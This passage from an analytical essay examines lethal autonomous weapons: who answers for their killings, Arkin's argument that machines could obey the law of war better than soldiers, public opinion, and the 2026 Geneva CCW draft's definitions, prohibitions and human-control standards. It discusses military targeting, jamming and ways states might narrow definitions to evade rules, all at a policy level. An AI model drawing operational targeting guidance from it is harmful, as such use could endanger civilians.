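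He compares the weapon with a child soldier, who is too independent for his commander to control but understands too little to be blamed. Since fighting justly requires that someone can answer for each death, he concludes that using such weapons is unethical. He adds that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible for the death and why it happened.

Who is to blame depends largely on how independent the machine is. Sparrow's bomber has something like beliefs and values, and it revises them. He explicitly excludes existing weapons because he thinks they raise no problems that other long-range weapons don't. The Russian drones that hit Zaporizhzhia matched images against a list of objects, so on his account the people who sent them are to blame, as they would be with any other long-range weapon. *Warfare* makes the same point about all current systems, because a person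 still decides to switch the weapon on.

Moral blame does not guarantee legal liability, however. Take the commander from the previous section, who sends a drone to find tanks on a road. It destroys a bus. There are several ways in which the law might hold someone to account:

| Who might answer | What someone would have to prove | Why this may fail |
|---|---|---|
| The commander, for a war crime | At the International Criminal Court, normally that she meant to kill civilians or knew it would happen in the ordinary course of events | She expected the drone to hit tanks |
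| Her superior, through command responsibility | That a subordinate committed or was about to commit a crime, and that he knew or should have known and failed to prevent or punish it | If she committed no crime, he had none to prevent, and a drone cannot commit one |
| The manufacturer, in a civil court | That the drone had a defect and that the defect caused the deaths | The manual may have stated the error rate, and the families may have to sue in a foreign country |
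| The state | That its forces carried out the attack and that the attack broke its legal obligations | A careful, honest mistake may break none |

Reckless commanders are easier to hold responsible than the table may suggest. In the earlier example, only about a third of the vehicles the software labelled as tanks were tanks. A commander who knew this and launched anyway could hardly claim she expected to hit only tanks, and some international judges have accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. She might also have broken the rule against indiscriminate attacks. The gap remains when a commander launches with care, the testers do their work properly, and the drone does something none of them could have foreseen.

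The same gap exists when a careful pilot mistakes a bus for a tank. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war and objects only to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible. But investigators can ask a pilot what he saw and whether he should have looked again. Nobody was there to ask when the drone made its match, so investigators have to examine the earlier decisions of the people who chose the area, trained the software and approved the launch.

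Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, regards sharing responsibility as a solution, because a military hierarchy already divides it among many people. Each would answer for their own part. But a disaster can result from several small faults, none of which deserves a serious penalty. Heyns also doubted that commanders would understand the programming well enough to be criminally liable for it.

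Champagne and Tonkens make a bolder proposal in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. They suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This guarantees that there is an identifiable person to hold responsible, and it would probably make that person careful. The arrangement works well when the consequence is resignation or compensation. It is much less convincing as a ground for prison, because agreeing to take the blame for an unforeseeable event does not make someone guilty of it.

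State responsibility is the most promising answer for the victims, since it doesn't depend on finding one person who is criminally to blame. A government could agree to pay compensation for every civilian its autonomous weapons kill unlawfully, whatever the cause. But this would deter less than the threat of a trial, and victims often have no court that can order a foreign government to pay.

Holding someone responsible requires evidence, whatever the legal route. Heyns proposed that militaries name a responsible person before each use, fit the weapons with recorders and review the footage whenever the weapons kill someone. Without such records in the Libyan case, outsiders still cannot tell whether the Kargu-2 chose its own targets. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), the draft text in the Geneva talks now recognises that responsibility cannot pass to machines.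 That rules out blaming the machine, but a prosecutor would still have to identify the person responsible.

### Few people, many killings

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, worries that cheap drones could become weapons of mass destruction, because a single person could launch thousands of attacks with weapons that need no operator. CSIS estimates that a typical piloted drone strike takes three to six people, so 10,000 simultaneous strikes would take 30,000 to 60,000. Autonomous drones would still need people to build, transport and launch them, but not to fly them.

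Anyone who wants to massacre a population today needs many helpers, and some of them may refuse, desert or warn the victims. Autonomous weapons remove this safeguard. Heyns feared that governments would use them to put down demonstrations or terrorise their own people, and he cited the observation that robots don't question their commanders or stage coups.

One objection is that a few people can already kill thousands with a large bomb, but very few groups own one, and it destroys the city along with its inhabitants. Drones could pick out people and leave the buildings standing. A better objection is that such an attack would be hard to carry out. Ten thousand drones would need many lorries, and an intelligence service may notice the factory, the purchases or the convoy. Defences will also improve. These obstacles make it unlikely that a lone killer could do this soon, but they would hinder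 a government much less.

Technical flaws are less of a safeguard in Russell's scenario than elsewhere in the debate. An army that wants to obey the law needs a classifier that can tell farmers from fighters, but someone who wants to kill everyone in a valley doesn't. For the same reason, rules about careful use would do little to prevent such an attack. Limits on how many small anti-personnel weapons anyone makes, and on who can buy them, would do more.

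### Wars that cost the attacker less

People are reluctant to die, to lose relatives or to kill, and this reluctance restrains governments as well as soldiers. Heyns argued that autonomous weapons could weaken this restraint on the side that owns them until the use of force becomes mostly a financial or diplomatic question. He also challenged the usual comparison between sending robots and sending troops, because if the public would not support a ground invasion, the alternative to robots may be no attack at all.

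His argument can hold even if each war kills fewer people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government fights two wars in a decade and each kills 10,000 civilians. Autonomous weapons cut the deaths per war by 40%, to 6,000, but make war so much easier that the government fights four. The total rises from 20,000 to 24,000. With a 40% cut, total deaths increase if wars become more than about 1.7 times as frequent (1 ÷ 0.6).

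Critics answer that this reasoning would also condemn body armour and precise bombs, since they too reduce the attacker's losses. Heyns replied that lowering a risk is different from removing it, because a side that risks nobody is no longer taking part in a war in the usual sense. This is a fair answer about body armour, but it doesn't show that autonomy is the problem, since a pilot who flies a drone from another continent is already safe. Compared with remote control, autonomy reduces the need for staff and communications.

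It is also unclear how many wars the fear of casualties prevents. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and kept fighting despite enormous losses. Both sides in that war have drones and both suffer, so it does not match the picture of a rich country killing from perfect safety. That picture fits better when a strong state attacks a weak armed group. Heyns warned that a group unable to reach the strong state's soldiers may attack that state's civilians instead.

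Machines could also start or widen a fight that no government wanted. Asaro points out that a weapon that can open fire by itself can do so even when political leaders have decided against it. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* lists a related military concern, that failures could spread between systems at machine speed. This danger, unlike the lower cost of war, comes from autonomy itself. It is most serious along a tense border in peacetime, where a mistaken shot can start a war.

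### Could machines behave better than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made the best-known moral case for letting machines decide to kill. He assumes that war is inevitable and that militaries will eventually use autonomous systems in it (The World, 2013). He therefore thinks engineers should try to make the machines obey the law better than people do. His *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* gives six reasons to expect that the machines could.

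A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure, whereas a frightened soldier may shoot first. It feels no fear or anger, may have sensors better than human eyes, and can combine information from many sources faster than a person can. It also need not interpret new facts to fit what it already expects, a human habit that Arkin believes contributed to the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot that serves alongside soldiers could also report their crimes, and its presence alone might prevent some.

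For evidence about soldiers, he relies on a US Army survey from Iraq. It covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in August and September 2006, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*. Among the results that Arkin cites:

- About 10% of soldiers and Marines reported mistreating civilians, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property without need.
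- Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that all civilians deserve dignity and respect.
- 17% thought that troops should treat all civilians as insurgents.
- 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian.
- 28% of soldiers and 31% of Marines had faced an ethical situation in which they didn't know what to do, despite training.

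Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians, which supports his point about emotion. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* that 41% of soldiers and 44% of Marines would have allowed torture to save a comrade.

The Army played these results down. According to *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (Wood, 2007), its acting surgeon general said that the troops had not acted on such thoughts. That claim is hard to believe, because the same survey found that about a tenth of them had done so.

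The percentages are less certain than Arkin's list suggests. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, tabulate the same survey and find only 44% of soldiers willing to report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian, whereas Arkin's figure implies 55%. They also give 13% for needless damage to property by soldiers, which is more than his 10% for all mistreatment together. The sources may have treated missing answers differently, but both sets of figures are bad.

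The survey gives good evidence that soldiers have room for improvement, but almost none that robots would do better. It measured attitudes and mostly minor abuses by troops who searched houses and manned checkpoints, which autonomous drones don't do. A drone usually takes over work from a missile, a pilot or an artillery crew, and the survey did not cover how often these hit the wrong target. It also did not compare people with machines, because there was no robot in Iraq to compare them with.

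Training can also improve soldiers' conduct more cheaply, and although the evidence is limited, it is a serious alternative to a robot that does not exist. The Army responded with a session of 60 to 90 minutes in which officers showed clips from films such as *Platoon* and discussed them with their own troops. Warner and colleagues compared random samples from one brigade before and after the training. Reports of needless damage to property fell from 13.6% of 397 soldiers to 5.0% of 421, and willingness to report a comrade for mistreating a civilian rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. The study had no untrained comparison group for the same months, so calmer fighting may explain part of the change, especially since the intensity of combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct. Soldiers may also have learned which answers their officers wanted.

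The absence of emotion also has drawbacks. Heyns granted that robots would not kill out of revenge or panic and would not rape. But they would not feel compassion, and they would torture if someone programmed them to. Arkin cites a wartime finding that only 15% of 400 American soldiers had fired at the enemy in an engagement, although 80% had the opportunity. Historians have since questioned that figure. If it is even partly right, it reflects a reluctance to kill that has probably saved many lives and that a machine would lack.

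Autonomous weapons may also change the people who use them. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that handing killing over to a system turns it into an authorised routine, which wears down moral restraint in those who order it. A calm bureaucracy can also commit atrocities, and Arkin's list of human failings barely covers atrocities of that kind.

Asaro's simpler reply is that if software can recognise civilians better than soldiers can, the army should give it to the soldiers as an adviser and leave the decision with them. Remote control already keeps operators out of danger, so they have less reason to panic, but Arkin notes that killing from a great distance can numb people to what they are doing. Asaro's proposal also depends on a working radio link. When jamming cuts the link, the army must either let the machine decide or call off the attack. Anyone who favours letting the machine decide then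 has to show that the attack is worth the extra risk to civilians.

A related argument from precision holds that an army might even have a duty to use an autonomous weapon if it would harm fewer civilians than any alternative. Some human rights groups have similarly urged armies to use guided bombs where they have them. Asaro accepts the preference for guided bombs over carpet bombing but argues that precision only makes better conduct possible, since an army can also use a precise weapon to kill the wrong people.

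The argument that autonomous weapons could spare civilians depends on what they replace. A drone that finds one rocket launcher may well spare people whom an artillery barrage would have killed, but it adds deaths if the army would otherwise have held its fire or could have used a piloted drone. The success rates from Ukraine do not settle the matter because they leave out bystanders. Arkin calls his own work very preliminary and lists the ability to tell fighters from civilians among the "daunting problems" still to solve. His case is a good reason for research, but to justify fielding today's weapons in towns, it still needs a fair trial in which a machine harms fewer civilians than trained people with the same sensors.

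### Public opinion and the law

Campaigners often cite polls because autonomous weapons may already be unlawful if the public finds them abhorrent. This argument rests on the Martens Clause, which dates from an 1899 peace conference in The Hague and protects people in war even where no treaty covers their case. The clause refers to the principles of humanity and the "dictates of public conscience".

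Simple polls show opposition to autonomous weapons. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter published a survey of 1,000 Americans, of whom 55% opposed them. In December 2018 Ipsos polled people in 26 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and found 61% opposed. Of these opponents, 66% said that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and 54% said that the weapons would be unaccountable. The dignity and responsibility arguments evidently appeal to people outside philosophy too.

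Survey experiments make the result look less firm. In these experiments, researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of a scenario so they can trace differences in the answers to the scenario. Michael Horowitz ran two with American respondents, reported in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016). Support for developing the weapons rose significantly when people read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. Willingness to use the weapons rose a good deal when using them would protect American troops.

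Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, tested why people oppose autonomous weapons. In their experiment with a large American sample, attitudes depended significantly on whether people believed that these weapons made more errors than weapons under human control. They found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity made people more hostile. This seems at odds with the Ipsos result. People may choose the moral objection when a pollster offers it as a reason and still care more about accidents when they have to weigh the two. Both experiments used Americans, so they provide little evidence about opinion in countries more likely to be attacked with these weapons.

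Heyns read the Martens Clause as prohibiting weapons that offend the public conscience. Many governments read it more weakly, as a reminder that customary law still applies where no treaty does. The International Court of Justice cited the clause in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons and called it an effective means of dealing with new military technology. But the judges did not conclude that nuclear weapons were illegal in every circumstance, even though many people abhor them.

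The clause also refers to conscience, which suggests a settled moral conviction. A lawyer who relied on the 61% would have to explain why so much of the opposition fades when a rival acquires the weapon or the machine turns out to be accurate. The polls are better evidence in a parliament than in a court, because they can show a government that voters would accept a treaty and what they would want it to prevent.

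## Banning some autonomous weapons and limiting the rest

Many governments that want new rules on autonomous weapons favour a two-tier approach, which would ban some of these weapons and restrict the use of the others. The CCW already treats older weapons in both ways, since one of its protocols prohibits blinding lasers and another lets armies lay mines under certain conditions. In the last week of the Geneva talks, Switzerland said it would judge the draft partly by whether it kept "clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulations of others", according to an automatic transcript of the session (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

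On 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the CCW body that holds these talks, adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible agreement. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the report containing them as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The elements are not binding, but Russia and the United States accepted them, so they are a good guide to what even sceptical governments will agree to in writing.

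### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Paragraph 25 of the elements defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as, in essence, a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. A provisional version from November 2024, which the Congressional Research Service (2025) quotes, had "identify and/or select". That wording might have covered a missile that only had to recognise a ship the launch crew had already chosen.

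Hours before the adoption, the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them. According to the United Nations transcript, he added that the group had considered definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function and had not adopted them. A definition based on capability covers a drone from the start if it is able to attack alone. If the definition depended on use, an army could keep that drone outside the rules until it stopped requiring an operator to approve each strike. If it depended on design, a manufacturer could avoid the rules by describing the drone as piloted.

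The drawback is that outsiders can't easily check a weapon's capability. It may depend on software that an update can add overnight, and analysts still disagree about what the Kargu-2 could do in Libya.

The word "lethal" caused a separate dispute. South Korea wanted the definition to mention lethal force. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, many other countries thought the word unnecessary because the law of war does not classify weapons by whether they kill. The compromise kept "lethal" in the name but added that a weapon still counts when its use kills nobody, such as when a drone destroys an unstaffed radar station.

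Setting a target profile does not exempt a weapon from the definition either. People set the profile of every autonomous weapon, so such an exemption would leave the definition covering almost nothing. A commander who picks the class "tank" tells the drone what to look for, but the drone still determines which vehicle to hit.

The definition excludes weapons that attack a "specific group of targets" chosen by people. These resemble the weapons the Pentagon classes as semi-autonomous, which include certain "fire and forget" guided missiles, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) notes.

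Delegates argued at length about where to put the word "specific". Bangladesh warned that "a specific group of targets" could let a weapon pick individual targets from a broad category. It preferred "a group of specific targets", which would make clear that a person had determined every target. The Red Cross, Panama and Colombia also wanted that wording. According to the United Nations transcript, Ireland was concerned that the operator's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates, so it backed a Brazilian proposal to tie the exception to the time and circumstances of the attack.

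The text kept "specific group of targets", but the chair's explanation partly addressed Bangladesh's concern. He said the phrase means a grouping, such as a particular formation, that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined. It does not cover a category within which the weapon determines what to attack. He invited delegations to comment on this reading, and none disputed it.

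But his explanation included no time limit, so it does not answer Ireland's point. The swarm that arrives twenty minutes late and hunts down a scattered tank formation would probably still fall outside the definition, because people chose that formation. The family in the farmhouse would then have the protection of the ordinary law of war but not of rules written specially for autonomous weapons.

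### Three weapons put to the test

A warship's missile-defence gun clearly meets the definition, since it selects incoming objects and fires at them by itself. It meets the definition even if a sailor can stop it, because it can complete the attack without her. The definition therefore covers weapons that armed forces have had for years. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, already listed air-defence systems, active protection systems, robotic sentry guns and loitering weapons that can engage targets autonomously. Meeting the definition does not make a weapon illegal. On the open sea, the crew can foresee and limit what the gun will hit, so they may use it as long as they respect the restrictions.

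The Harpy also meets the definition when soldiers send it to search a valley for enemy radars, because they have specified only a category of target and the Harpy dives onto whichever radar it finds transmitting. The answer is less clear if scouts have located one air-defence battery and the soldiers launch the Harpy at it. The soldiers have chosen the target, which suggests that the exception applies, but the Harpy can still choose and dive onto another radar that switches on nearby. The chair said only that delegations should read the two sentences "together and consistently".

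A drone that can only follow and strike the one tank its operator has marked falls outside the definition, because the operator selected the target. But many drones may have a search mode as well as target lock. On the chair's reading, such a drone probably counts as autonomous even when its operator uses only the lock, because it can still select targets. That makes sense for rules about testing, since someone may later switch on the search mode, but less sense for rules about a single attack in which a person chose the tank.

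### What the prohibitions add to existing law

The prohibitions took shape in successive drafts. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December 2025, contained three on the use of autonomous weapons:

| Prohibited use | Nearest existing rule | What the new wording adds |
|---|---|---|
| Using an autonomous weapon that by its nature causes unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot comply with IHL | The same prohibitions, for every weapon | Almost nothing |
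| Using one if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects in attack as IHL requires | The ban on attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit | An explicit demand to foresee the effects |
| Attacking civilians or civilian objects with one | The duty of distinction | Nothing |

The two-tier approach is meant to ban some weapons outright, but its prohibition on weapons that cannot comply with IHL may not cover any existing weapon. To apply it, a lawyer would have to show that a weapon has no lawful use, and an army can use almost any weapon lawfully somewhere. Even a drone with very poor image recognition could attack tanks in an empty desert. The protocol on blinding lasers instead describes a device, so a soldier can tell whether he is holding one.

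Requiring people to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects is much more useful, because the requirement depends on the circumstances of each attack. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that expands the Geneva Conventions, already bans attacks using means whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the treaty requires. The draft adds that someone must be able to anticipate those effects.

Anticipating a weapon's effects and limiting them are different tasks. In the earlier example of the road with ten tanks, a commander who knows the classifier's error rates can anticipate that about two strikes in three will hit something other than a tank. She cannot limit this without changing the settings or the place, so she is not allowed to launch if the other vehicles are civilian. Suppose instead that engineers trained the classifier on summer pictures and snow has fallen. It may still work well,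 but nobody knows, so she cannot anticipate the effects and is not allowed to launch until someone has tested it. Anticipating the effects does not require predicting every hit, because the law judges an attacker by what she could expect beforehand, as Singapore pointed out in the debate on the human role.

The Red Cross regards this prohibition as an application of existing law. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called it essential and linked it to another provision in the July draft, which required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. An inspector could have checked those requirements. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the adopted text still restricts systems that cannot comply with IHL but no longer refers to any of these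 four properties. The chair's later summary mentions a weaker requirement, that people can understand how the weapons will be used and what effects to expect. An army could meet that requirement with a good manual, even if nobody could work out after an attack why the weapon had selected its target.

Some governments also deny that the prohibitions add anything. Speaking only for itself, Türkiye declared on the final evening that the paragraphs containing "must" merely reflect obligations each state already has. It noted that it never joined Additional Protocol I, and it refused to treat the new wording as evidence of customary law, which binds states regardless of the treaties they have signed. The United States has not joined the protocol either. A written duty to limit a weapon's effects would be newest for countries outside the protocol, so they have the most reason to read it narrowly.

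### What delegates took out

The December draft also had a clause against "manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that states cannot use in compliance with IHL, except for the few they might need for training and for developing countermeasures. The chair removed the clause on 3 September. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. He suggested that future negotiations could take the matter up again. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal, and Armenia would have liked the text to address the risk that such weapons reach someone other than the intended buyer.

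Losing the clause matters less than it seems, because it covered only weapons with no lawful use. A company could have kept selling drones that recognise people, as long as it could describe one lawful attack using them. The clause would still have established that manufacturers and exporters can be responsible before anyone fires a weapon. Without it, the prohibitions apply mainly to the person who uses the weapon.

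Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted text also dropped its references to design and development and to ethical considerations, and blames changes that "certain states, including Russia and the United States" insisted on. The reference to design matters because engineers build a weapon's internal limits long before a commander sees it. If they left out a way to keep a drone inside an area, the commander can't add one just before an attack. The December draft's reference to ethics asked for "due regard for ethical considerations" within the chain of command, and it is hard to see how an officer could fail to meet such a vague standard.

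States also disagreed about which law should govern the weapons. The UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (December 2025) affirmed that both international humanitarian law (IHL) and human rights law apply to autonomous weapons. According to the United Nations transcript of the Geneva talks, Panama and Bangladesh argued that IHL is not the only law that applies in war, while Israel objected that a broad reference to international law could import obligations from other legal fields. Human Rights Watch describes the resulting text as limited to IHL. The chair's summary a few days later used the phrase "international law applicable in armed conflict", which seems broader, since human rights law still applies during war. Both versions leave out policing in peacetime, where the moral case against letting machines decide to kill is much stronger.

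### Tanks, buses and people

The Red Cross accepted the July draft as a basis for negotiations but wants any treaty to contain two further rules. One would allow autonomous weapons to target only "military objectives by nature". Under IHL, an object can be a lawful target in four ways. A tank is a military objective by nature because it exists to fight. A bus becomes one by use when it carries soldiers. A hill may become one by location if it overlooks a supply road, and a hotel may become one by purpose if the army plans to turn it into a barracks.

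The ICRC bases its argument on how quickly an object can become or stop being a military target. A tank is very likely to remain one all day, but a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may go back to carrying schoolchildren in the afternoon, and it will look the same to a camera.

Suppose, hypothetically, that each hour 10% of the buses still in military use return to civilian use. After one hour 90% are still lawful targets, but after six hours only about 53% are (0.9⁶). A drone that recognises these buses perfectly would still hit a civilian bus almost half the time at the end of a six-hour search. A better classifier would not help, because the drone has identified the bus correctly. The commander has to shorten the search or choose another kind of target.

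Restricting targets in this way removes a whole class of mistakes and does little to hinder an army that wants to attack tanks, warships and radars. It doesn't prevent other errors, such as mistaking an excavator for a tank.

The rule would restrict an army more if its enemy uses civilian equipment. Armed groups often fight from ordinary pickup trucks, which a lawyer might call military by use rather than by nature. The same could apply to the lorry full of ammunition outside the bakery, or to a shop-bought drone carrying a grenade. If such drones did not count as military by nature, the rule would stop a base from using an automatic gun against them, even though shooting one down over an empty field endangers hardly anyone. A treaty could avoid this by defining armed drones as military by nature. The rule would still have put the gas station in Zaporizhzhia off limits, whatever the attackers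 believed about who bought fuel there.

Earlier drafts contained such a restriction. The ICRC describes it as a limit to military objectives by nature, but the December 2025 version says only "military objects", a looser term that might include a bus while it is carrying soldiers. By July 2026 the restriction had been removed entirely. During the final week, the ICRC asked delegates to restore the stricter version.

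Its other proposal would ban autonomous weapons that attack people. The ban would cover any weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any weapon with a target profile that represents people in some other way. The quoted wording resembles the definition in the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. The part about target profiles covers weapons that do not need anyone to come close. It might also stop an army from evading the ban with a profile such as "rifle", which would usually mean targeting the person carrying it.

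A drone that attacks tanks would remain legal even though tanks have crews, because its target profile represents the vehicle. The drones that killed soldiers near Bakhmut in 2024 would be illegal, and so would a sentry gun that fires at anyone who crosses a line.

The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which these weapons would not create a significant risk of breaking the law. A sensor may not detect that a soldier has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. The ICRC also warns that if such weapons are developed, police forces might use them and armed groups or criminals might obtain them.

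Opponents can reply that enemy soldiers are lawful targets and that some places contain nobody else, such as a trench line from which every civilian fled a year ago. Banning a drone attack there would go beyond existing law, as the ICRC openly intends. But even without civilians, the problem of surrender remains. A soldier who wants to surrender to a human enemy can shout, wave or put down his rifle and expect to be understood, but he doesn't know what a drone's software would recognise. People who find the dignity argument unconvincing can still accept this argument for the ban.

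The proposed ban has little immediate chance of success. *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, by the campaign group Article 36, called the ban's absence from an earlier draft "unlikely to be resolved in the near term", though the group considers the ban critical for protecting civilians.

### Whether existing law is enough

Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions. According to the transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, it argued that IHL applies fully to weapons that use AI, that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. Russia has probably used such weapons, which gives it an interest in opposing limits, but governments without that interest could make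 the same case.

The argument starts from the fact that IHL regulates attacks regardless of the weapon used. A strike on a bus that would be unlawful from a piloted aircraft is also unlawful from a drone without a pilot. A new rule would therefore either repeat existing law unnecessarily or forbid attacks that are lawful today, possibly including attacks that would have spared civilians. The table above gives this argument some support, because two of its three prohibitions add almost nothing to existing law.

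A specific ban can still be useful when it repeats a general rule. States agreed to ban blinding laser weapons in 1995 even though a general rule against unnecessary suffering already existed. The ban meant that nobody had to argue about how much suffering was unnecessary before telling a manufacturer to stop.

A related objection is that broad bans would prohibit useful defences. UNODA's *What are LAWS?* lists defensive systems, including mines and missile defence, as the most common weapons with autonomous functions. Singapore gave the example of an air-defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds, too fast for a person to intervene meaningfully. A ban on everything that meets the definition in paragraph 25 would take this protection away from ships and cities.

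Missile defence is a good reason to reject a total ban, but a much weaker objection to the two-tier approach, which was meant to leave such defences in use. Even the stricter rules that the Red Cross wants would allow them, since it counts missiles as military by nature. The rules would affect a sentry gun that fires at people, or an automatic gun at a gate that fires at a lorry carrying a bomb. Governments that want to keep those weapons could not use missile defence to justify them and would have to defend them on their merits.

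The weakest point in the claim that existing law suffices is that lawyers can disagree about what the law requires when nobody is monitoring an attack. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Its drafters in the 1970s could usually assume that someone would be there to notice. Suppose a commander launches a drone on a six-hour search and then loses contact. One lawyer could argue that she breaks no rule by failing to stop it, because nothing has become apparent to her. Another could argue that she should never have launched a weapon she could not call back. A time limit for such searches would settle much of this disagreement without changing the principles of IHL. Russia would let each government decide, while Austria fears that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations"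 would undermine the law.

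## What human judgement and control requires

Russia and Austria disagree about new rules, yet both say people must control autonomous weapons. They can agree on this because "control" can mean anything from approving every shot to setting a search area the day before. Governments and campaigners have proposed three standards for how much control is enough.

### Three standards applied to one attack

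Suppose a commander sends a group of drones to search 100 square kilometres for enemy vehicles. They will search for six hours, and she expects jamming to cut her link to them soon after launch.

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It argued that someone who presses a fire button because a computer prompts her to, without understanding the situation, controls the weapon only in name. Article 36 (2016) later proposed four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the surroundings; timely human judgement, with the potential to intervene; and accountability. The six-hour search would probably not meet the second and third elements, because the commander's information goes out of date and nobody can intervene. But Article 36 offered the elements as a framework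 for discussion and set no threshold for any of them, so a government could claim to meet them with very little control.

The US standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", concerns the decision to use force more than the handling of the weapon. The Congressional Research Service explains that it requires broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control. US diplomats have pointed out that an operator who approves every proposed strike by reflex has control but exercises hardly any judgement. Under this standard, the commander could launch the search if she had seriously considered the place, the time, the weapon's test results and the law. The drones would have to stop at the limits she set, but she would not need to be able to call them back.

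The third standard, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", comes from the Geneva talks. Human Rights Watch (2025) treats it as related to meaningful human control, but its meaning was unsettled for a long time. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair was still asking delegations in 2025 whether people could exercise judgement and control indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target. By the final week many delegations accepted that they could. The Red Cross told the meeting, according to the United Nations transcript, that the law of war requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly.

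That week the chair also reversed the phrase to "control and human judgment". Israel supported the change because it thought the old order suggested someone had to control the weapon continuously. Norway called the reversal a major concession. Pakistan worried that if only the judgement had to be human, a reader might conclude a machine could control itself.

A more important dispute concerned what a commander must still be able to do after launch. The chair's redraft let people exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the anticipated effects that the attack would comply with the law. Pakistan objected that a commander could satisfy this rule by determining this in good faith, even if she then had no way to restrain the weapon. Its delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act.

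Ireland proposed that people should remain able to act on their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore replied that this seemed to imply constant control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy. Norway read the proposal more narrowly, as meaning that if the law requires a person to make a judgement at some moment, she must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon at that moment.

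Norway's reading is the most defensible of these. Under it, nobody would have to steer a missile-defence gun over an empty sea, because an engagement lasts only a few seconds and rarely calls for a second judgement. A six-hour search over inhabited land almost certainly will call for one, so the commander would need a working link to the weapon, a shorter search or a safer area.

Governments have not accepted that reading as a legal duty. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States sought flexibility on how people exercise judgement. On the final evening, Türkiye stated for the record that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase, according to the United Nations transcript. The Geneva standard is therefore closer to the American one than campaigners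 wanted.

### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to define what makes control meaningful in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision process that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for a system that includes both machines and people.

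The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. A commander who wants to destroy a tank also has a reason to wait if the tank has broken down beside civilians queueing for bread. If her drone can't detect the queue, or detects it and attacks anyway, its behaviour does not track her reasons. She could still satisfy the condition by sending the drone somewhere without civilians, where she would not have that reason to wait.

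The second condition, tracing, requires that an outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system. That person must understand what the system can do and that others may hold her morally responsible for its effects. The "blank check" that Champagne and Tonkens proposed would not meet this condition by itself, since an officer can accept responsibility for a machine she doesn't understand.

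Because control depends on these conditions, the human's position in the loop is a poor measure of it. An operator who approves forty targets an hour from a list is in the loop but may fail both conditions. A missile-defence gun that fires without human approval may meet both if its crew understands it and keeps it away from airliners.

The account is harder to use as a rule. Tracking comes in degrees, and no instrument measures it. The word "moral" excludes the wishes of a commander intent on massacre, but even honest commanders disagree about which reasons matter and how much. An inspector could test part of the tracing condition by asking an officer to explain how her weapon may fail. To test tracking, the inspector would have to try the weapon in many situations where a good commander would change her mind.

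### The measures in the Geneva text

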